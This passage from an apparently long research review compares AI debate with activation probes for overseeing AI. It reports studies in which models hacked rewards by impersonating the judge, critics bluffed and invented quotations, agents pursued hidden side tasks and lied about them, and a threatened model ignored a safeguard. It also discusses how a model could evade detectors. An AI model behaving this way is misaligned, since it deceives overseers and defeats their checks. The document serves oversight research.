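where A and B are the two sides. If A won 59 percent of verdicts when it used a technique and 41 percent when its opponent did, the shift would be 9 points. The measured shift was 8.6 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The techniques helped whichever side used them, including the one accusing an innocent person.

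The estimates for single techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant alone. The experiment therefore supports an overall effect but doesn't show which techniques work. The longer speeches also contained an additional supporting reason, so the estimate for length doesn't measure style alone.

The study's design probably makes the effect larger than it would be in an ordinary debate. Liu and colleagues showed every manipulated debate to six AI models and kept it only if at least one model's verdict moved towards the manipulating side and none moved away. They regenerated the debates that failed. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric selected because it had already swayed a judge. Training would select rhetoric in much the same way, by rewarding whatever wins, but untrained debaters might do less damage.

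The other feature is that the opponent never replied to the manipulation, because the researchers rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged. Debate relies on an opponent to point out fallacies and empty jargon, and a reply might well have helped. The 30 percent of participants who correctly identified the side using a biased style sided with it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. But they answered the question about style after giving their verdict, so some may have noticed the style because they already disagreed with the argument.

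People were also right more often when the culprit's accuser spoke first (63 percent) than when the accuser spoke second (41 percent). But the accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the difference could come from the first pair being easier to solve.

### Training on the judge's verdicts

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, but most experiments have only used debates between already trained models to help a judge. An early exception was *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which trained a model by having it debate itself. Earlier attempts to train debaters had not made judges significantly more accurate.

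*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether debate can stop a model from exploiting the judge that scores it during training. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model trains on scores from another AI, which often leads to reward hacking.

The team used competition mathematics problems because the answers could be checked, but did not use those answers in training. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class wrote a solution as Alice and criticised it as Bob. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. It voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. In the comparison runs, the judge saw only Alice's solution.

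At its peak, the model trained without a critic solved 72.6 percent of new problems, and the model trained with debate solved 74.7 percent. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3 percent, so debate closed

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45 percent

of the gap. Kenton and colleagues attach more importance to what happened after the peak. Without a critic, accuracy soon fell while the judge's scores kept rising. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. Developers who have no correct answers to check against can't tell when to stop training, so a method that doesn't get worse is valuable to them.

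The team tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares its verdicts with the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of right solutions the judge approved, TN the number of wrong ones it rejected, FP the number of wrong ones it approved, and FN the number of right ones it rejected. An MCC of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose 73 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge approves 70 of those and 9 of the 27 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 88 percent and its MCC is 0.68. If Alice learns to get 20 wrong solutions approved instead of 9, the judge's accuracy drops only to 77 percent, but its MCC falls to 0.32. In the experiment, MCC declined steadily without a critic and held up for much longer with debate.

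When Alice trained without a critic, she learned crude tricks. Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of her solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or Bob. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Alice didn't develop these tricks in debate training, although she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

The two-point difference in peak accuracy rests on three runs without a critic and four with debate. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate's peak is really higher at 99.87 percent, but they accept that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent. The debate runs also changed the model more slowly, because they used a learning rate a quarter as large and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. This may account for some of the delay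 in reward hacking, though it wouldn't easily explain the higher peak.

### Critics who learn to bluff

Debate training worked only when the team limited the length of Bob's critiques. The limit ranged from 50 to 150 words across runs. Without a limit, the critiques grew longer and Bob won on almost every problem. In a blog post of the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that accuracy then collapsed. A likely reason is that if Bob wins whether or not Alice is right, she gets the same reward for good and bad solutions.

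Even within the limits, Bob used bold type and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. When the team weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning, Bob invented quotations and attributed them to Alice. Giving Alice a rebuttal made up for much of the judge's weakness. Brown-Cohen and Kenton tolerate some dishonesty from Bob because they discard him after training and keep only the model's ability to write Alice's first answer. But they worry that a limit short enough to stop Bob from bluffing may also stop him from explaining a subtle error.

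In 2026, Wells and others trained a solver and a critic to debate solutions to mathematics problems. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to make harsh, unfounded objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In the longer version of the debates, the critic would agree with a solution at first, then attack it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

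Critics exploited the judge in both experiments, but this did more damage in the one by Wells and others, and several differences in design help explain why. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model in that experiment could already solve most of the problems before training. If nearly every solution is right, a critic can usually win only by inventing a flaw. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, so Bob had real mistakes to find. They also limited Bob to a short critique, and their judge was more capable than the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Wells and others used as their weaker judge. When Wells and others tried a stronger judge, the exploitation developed more slowly.

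The solver can improve even while the judge gets worse, because the solver's reward depends on how differently the judge treats right and wrong solutions. Suppose a bluffing critic cuts the approval rate for right solutions from 90 to 40 percent and for wrong ones from 30 to 5 percent. The judge now rejects most right solutions, but a right solution is still much more likely to be approved than a wrong one. Whether a study reported success or failure would therefore depend on whether it measured the solver or the judge.

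Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment replaced training with a method that takes less compute. It sampled 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then selected the ones that did best with the judge. On programming problems, solutions selected by the judge's score alone were more convincing but less often correct. Adding a critic removed this effect, but selecting the critic's most effective critiques gave almost no further improvement.

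Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a fixed critic was no better than none, and concluded that Bob must learn alongside Alice. Different methods may explain the difference in results. Selection can only pick from what a model already writes, whereas training can develop tricks the original model would almost never have produced. An untrained critic may not be able to counter those tricks. Arcadia Alignment's main results also come from only 28 questions, too few to rule out a small benefit from a better critic.

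In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob only for correctly saying whether Alice's answer was right, and he learned to do this reasonably well. When they instead rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too erratic to learn from, or that the judge changed its verdict too rarely.

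## What each method can show that the other cannot

A debate judge decides whether an answer, such as a proposed solution, is correct. A researcher who studies a model's activations may learn a lot about how the model computed an answer without learning whether the answer is right. The table compares the two methods from the point of view of someone overseeing an AI.

| | Looking inside | Debate |
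|---|---|---|
| Object of judgement | How a model produced an output | Whether an answer or a piece of work is correct |
| What the person sees | Scores, labels, diagrams or sentences derived from activations | Arguments and evidence chosen by the debaters |
| How the AI's error comes to light | A warning signal, often with no location | An opponent names a flaw and the judge checks it |
| Risk of training the AI against the check | The AI computes in ways the tool doesn't register | The debaters learn to sway the judge |
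| Demands on the person | Little skill to act on a score, much more to know whether it deserves trust | Enough skill to check the last disputed step |

With either method, the person sees only selected information. A debater selects it to win. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debate can lead the judge to an interpretation that a debater chose, even if the verdict is right and every statement is accurate. For example, a judge might correctly conclude that a drug works but underestimate its side effects because one debater mentioned them only alongside worse ones. The rule that prunes an attribution graph isn't designed to favor a verdict, though it can still leave out important information.

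Having a critic can also make a weak judge less careful. Elasky and colleagues measured how often judges who reached correct verdicts had worked through the problem themselves. The smaller gpt-oss model did so in 67 to 82 percent of cases without a critic and 16 to 31 percent with one. The judges that benefited from debate still did so in at least 91 percent of cases.

Debate is meant for use in training, where having an opponent gives some protection. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, judges became more accurate as debaters trained to win, but not as consultants trained to persuade without an opponent. A detector that reads activations has no opponent to expose a model that learns to evade it. In an exchange on Redwood Research's site, a reader raised this worry, and the reply suggested trying several training methods and keeping the one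 with the best detector score, instead of training on that score directly. Choosing one of ten methods conveys at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits about the detector. Thousands of training steps could convey far more, giving the model many more chances to learn what the detector misses.

### A missing slash

Suppose a coding agent writes a function that lets users download files from the folder /srv/files. Before sending a file, the function checks that the requested path begins with "/srv/files". The path of another folder on the server, /srv/files-private, also begins with those characters, so the function will send anyone the private files. Checking for "/srv/files/", with a slash at the end, would fix this bug.

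In a debate, Alice defends the function and Bob requests "/srv/files-private/keys". A judge who has never written a program can compare the two pieces of text and see that the check lets the request through. The judge now knows what is wrong and how to test the repair.

The judge doesn't know whether the agent left the slash out on purpose. Bob could call it sabotage and Alice could call it carelessness, but both would be arguing from the same line of code, and careful programmers make this mistake too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this limit in methods that examine only inputs and outputs. For example, a test may show that threatening a model with deletion gets it to ignore a safeguard, but not why the safeguard failed or which components were responsible.

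Activations can contain evidence about the flaw itself, though it is less specific than Bob's. In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, Wiryadi (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of five open models as they read vulnerable Python functions and the repaired versions. The training pairs covered four types of weakness. Wiryadi then tested the probes on 147 real vulnerabilities of other types, each of which a programmer had fixed by changing one function. The probes gave the vulnerable version the higher risk score in 61 to 67 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

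When Wiryadi asked the same models for a written verdict, they usually gave the same answer for both versions. Their activations therefore contained information missing from the verdicts. Much of this information was available without a probe, from the probability the model assigned to "yes" after reasoning step by step. The probes did better than this probability for all five models, but the difference was statistically significant for only one.

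A high score for the download function would give a reviewer a reason to look again, but it wouldn't point to the missing slash. It also wouldn't show whether the slash was left out on purpose, because Wiryadi's probes read the model that reviews the code, not the one that wrote it. The most widely used coding agents are closed, so the companies deploying them can't read their activations.

*Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) looks for a representation of security inside the models that write code. It compares activations for secure and insecure snippets matched for language, task and context, and shuffles their order so that position can't explain a difference. But even if a model represents its own code as insecure, it may not have made the code insecure deliberately, because the representation may not have influenced what it wrote.

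### One denial from two models

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that activations can reveal something no argument about the text could establish. The researchers set aside the question of intent and looked for statements that a model believes to be false. In one test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, and only one was lying. After the researchers removed the models' reasoning, the transcripts were structurally identical, but a probe still ranked a lie above an honest denial 99.5 percent of the time. A judge who saw only those transcripts would have had no basis for identifying the lie, however good the debaters were.

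The probes were trained on about 153,000 conversations. About half contained a false statement, usually one that contradicted something earlier in the text, and the researchers could label these conversations without knowing what any model believed. They then tested the probes on agents carrying out computer tasks. Some agents had also been told to pursue a hidden side task. After each action, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" An agent that had knowingly worked on the side task would be lying if it answered "No". The researchers supplied the answers "No" and "Yes" in turn and took the difference between the probe's scores.

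On one set of tasks, the best probe ranked a side-task step above a harmless one 98.7 percent of the time, compared with 97.7 percent for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The gap was larger when the alarm was set to go off on 1 percent of harmless steps. For the biggest Qwen model, one type of probe then caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the side-task steps than a text monitor did. However, the monitors had no access to the agents' written reasoning, and the strongest commercial models blocked too many of the requests to compete.

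In the case of the download function, such a probe might distinguish an agent that planted the hole from one that overlooked it, because only the first would be lying when it said "No". But the agents in the experiment had instructions to pursue their side tasks, and the probe's results may differ for an agent that sabotages on its own initiative.

What a probe detects can also depend on which prompts the auditor uses. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. A probe of the model's activations caught 94 percent of the false denials when the prompt identified a business customer, but only 2 percent when it identified a free user. The model didn't promote the company to free users, and the researchers suggest that it may in a sense have believed its denial in that setting. Reading activations was also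 not always necessary. Across eight models with hidden goals, comparing the probabilities each model gave to an admission and a denial worked about as well as the probe.

### Must the evidence be behaviour?

Suppose the probe raised an alarm about the agent, and nobody could find anything wrong with its code. *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) argues that the alarm would not be enough to make a company withdraw the model. The essay imagines a tool that accurately reads what a model knows and reports that an action would have terrible consequences, probably not by accident. If people still can't see how the action would cause harm after an explanation, ryan_greenblatt expects that they won't make large sacrifices to prevent it, even if theory and experiments strongly support the tool. The essay concludes that evidence will have to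 rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand if it is to lead to strong action.

Internal evidence still has several uses. It can lead investigators to an input on which the model visibly misbehaves, or support one interpretation of past misconduct. Staff who trust it can take easy precautions, and a company could commit in advance to act on it.

Debate can help people understand more, for example by isolating the harmful part of an action and explaining how to test it. But ryan_greenblatt concedes that a problem may be so subtle or complex that even a well-run debate can't explain it. Internal evidence might reveal such a problem, but on this argument it wouldn't persuade anyone. A misaligned AI could then do harm without leaving evidence that people would act on. The missing slash is easily simple enough for a debate to explain, but a weakness that arises only when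 forty programs interact in a certain order might not be.

Aaron Scher objected in a comment that the essay asserts its main claim without much argument, and suggested studying how governments came to act on earlier dangers such as ozone-destroying chemicals. ryan_greenblatt accepted that the case needed spelling out. Francesca Gomez drew a comparison with medicine, where doctors sometimes treat patients because of abnormal electrical activity in the brain, even without outward signs. If a probe had a long record of predicting visible misbehaviour, people might come to act on the probe alone. This is plausible, but the record would have to come from misbehaviour that people could confirm, and it might not carry over to misconduct too complex for them to recognise.

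Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an essay quoted by ryan_greenblatt that the dispute over AI deception was so polarised partly because nobody could catch models "red-handed" thinking deceitful thoughts. He also wrote that there was no solid evidence of deception in truly real-world settings. That is no longer true, since agents have now broken into real organisations' systems and tried to mislead people.

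The investigations that followed mostly support ryan_greenblatt. Anthropic changed its explanation of its incidents mainly because of transcripts and reruns, and called the internal evidence on Mythos 5 only weakly suggestive. But "behaviour" is too narrow a term for the evidence people find convincing. When Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, an NLA provided a lead, but the decisive evidence was a set of faulty training examples, which are neither behaviour nor activations. The argument is stronger if it requires only that the evidence lead to something people can check for themselves.

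Rohin Shah's comment on the essay describes how interpretability can meet that requirement. Shah expects researchers to use what they learn from a circuit to produce behaviour. In one experiment, researchers used an activation atlas to predict that adding a baseball to an image of a grey whale would make the model classify it as a great white shark. People could see the classification change without understanding the atlas.

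### What neither method guarantees

Nanda used to believe that interpretability was the realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, because a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal processing. He now thinks this argument holds methods that study a model's behavior to a stricter standard than methods that study its internals. Interpretability tools also make errors, and researchers have no complete account of a model to check their findings against. Many of a model's computations may be untidy special cases that are hard to describe. Proving that something is absent is especially hard, since even a team that has explained 99 percent of a model can't rule out deception in the rest. A capable AI might also learn to arrange its computation so that the tools can't read it.

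Nanda doesn't expect methods based on inputs and outputs to be highly reliable against a much smarter AI either. He recommends using them alongside interpretability because the two may fail in different cases. If a text monitor and a probe each miss 20 percent of sabotage and their misses are independent, 4 percent gets past both. If they miss the same cases, adding the probe catches no more sabotage.

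Debate faces a different objection, which is that it rewards debaters for winning but doesn't control what aims they develop. A model might argue honestly because that wins, while having other aims that it would pursue once it was running a company's servers. Debaters with access to each other's activations could expose deception, but they might choose not to if both had the same hidden aim. The zero-sum reward is supposed to prevent this, but it can't be relied on to restrain a model that cares about something else more than winning.

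Defenders reply that debate only has to keep one generation of AI safe enough to help align the next, not work for every future system. Critics answer that nobody has a principled way to tell how capable debaters can become before the method fails. The defenders' plan is reasonable, but developers would need some way to notice that failure, and the verdicts alone might not reveal it. Buhl and colleagues expect exploration hacking to require new ways to examine a model's internals, which points to the same need.

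### Debaters who look inside each other

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a form of debate in which one debater can inspect the internals of an earlier copy of its opponent and win by showing the judge evidence of deceptive thinking. The judge would hear two specialists dispute what an activation means, instead of interpreting it alone.

Hubinger gives two reasons why this might fail. The debater assigned the less probable answer has to argue for something it doesn't believe, so a rule against all deception would forbid the debate. The debaters also need practice at catching deception, and this seems to require training deceptive models, which the method is meant to avoid. Researchers have since trained models with hidden goals for auditing games, so examples now exist, though they are artificial.

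In Kori, Rago and Toni's *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (2025), two agents debate an image classifier's decision. One argues for the class the network chose and the other for its second choice. They take turns putting forward features derived from the network's internal representation, which the system displays as regions of the image. The agents can disagree about whether a feature counts for or against a class.

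Kori and colleagues report that these exchanges are more faithful to the classifier than standard explanations. They measure faithfulness automatically, in one case by checking whether a substitute classifier, given the features from the exchange, chooses the same class as the original. This agreement is weaker evidence of faithfulness than changing a feature in the original network and observing the effect on its output. The system also explains a decision but does not help anyone judge whether it was right.

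Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026), in *The Confident Liar*, added a simpler signal to debates between language models: the probabilities the debaters gave to their own words. They used these probabilities to detect serious reasoning failures on a task that involved scoring work against a set of criteria. Detection scored 0.804 for the agent that built the argument but only 0.634 for the one that checked it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A judge who relied on these probabilities would therefore be worse at spotting failures by the critic, whose claims a weak judge most needs to check.

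### Assistants that explain models

In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, Steinhardt proposes that developers train AI assistants to interpret models. An assistant might learn to predict a model's behaviour from its activations, or to find the neurons that switch a behaviour on. To make the assistant's knowledge available to people, Steinhardt's team split one such assistant into an encoder, which reduces the activations to a short list of concepts, and a decoder, which answers questions using only that list. In principle, a person could replace the decoder, and developers could reward the encoder for lists that help the person answer correctly.

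Predictions about a model's behaviour have an advantage over debate as a source of rewards. Researchers can check them by running the model, so the reward doesn't have to depend on persuading a judge. Better predictions still wouldn't prove that the listed concepts describe the model's computation, as Jacovi and Goldberg showed with their example of highlights that were useful but misleading. Steinhardt also suggests training assistants to make claims that people can test themselves. Existing tools need much improvement, since reading activations didn't help AI readers predict the effects of changed prompts in the CHIVE tests.

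### Models that give the same answers

Debate offers little help in telling apart two models that behave identically on every available example. Suppose a company wants a classifier that identifies which of two professions a person has from text, but in its training data everyone in one profession is a man and everyone in the other is a woman. A classifier that detects gender gives the same answers on this data as one that detects profession, so a debater arguing against it has no mistake to point to.

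Researchers tried this with a small language model, Pythia-70M. The classifier they trained had mostly learned gender. On balanced data they had held back, its outputs matched people's gender 87 percent of the time and their profession only 62 percent. Using only the original data, they found the 67 sparse autoencoder features that contributed most to its answers and examined what each responded to. Fifty-five concerned gender. Switching those off raised the classifier's accuracy on profession to 89 percent. Retraining the final step brought it to 93 percent, as good as a classifier trained on balanced data.

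A feature that responds to "she" and "her" is easy to recognise and label, but it would be much harder to tell a feature for "true" from one for "what clever people believe to be true", since both respond to almost the same sentences.

The experiment also suggests how the two methods could work together. Once someone has found the gender features, a debater can propose a new test case, such as a man in the profession that had only women. A judge can see the classifier's mistake on that case without knowing what a sparse autoencoder is.

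### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have tested debate and internal evidence on the same task with the same judges. The comparison of probes with text monitors comes closest, but those monitors only read a transcript and don't debate.

Finding flaws like the missing slash would be a suitable task. Researchers would need one coding model that plants flaws knowingly and another that makes the same mistakes by accident, and would keep only the flaws that both wrote in the same form. Judges would see the code alone, with a debate, with internal evidence, or with both. They would say whether there was a flaw, where it was and whether the model knew about it, then decide whether to accept the code and whether to keep using the model. Debate should help most with finding the flaw, and internal evidence with judging what the model knew. But if the debaters were copies of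 the model that wrote the code, cross-examining them might also reveal something about what it knew.

The comparison would need a control for better questioning. *Pando* (2026) warns that an apparent benefit from internal evidence may only reflect better elicitation, meaning that a good prompt could have got the same information out of the model. The benefit to measure is

gain = best accuracy with answers, explanations and internal evidence − best accuracy with answers and explanations alone

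so the judges without internal evidence should get equally thorough questioning of the model. Some judges should also receive internal evidence from the wrong model, to show whether technical-looking material changes verdicts regardless of its content.

Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60 to 70 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group would need about

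7.84 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 353

independent judgements, or roughly 1,400 for the four main groups. Researchers could use AI judges for most of the preliminary work, but people would have to take part in the final comparison, since Carro and colleagues found that debate can help people and mislead a weak AI judge. The team should then train the coding model against each check and repeat the test, because the more accurate method at the start may be the easier one to fool.
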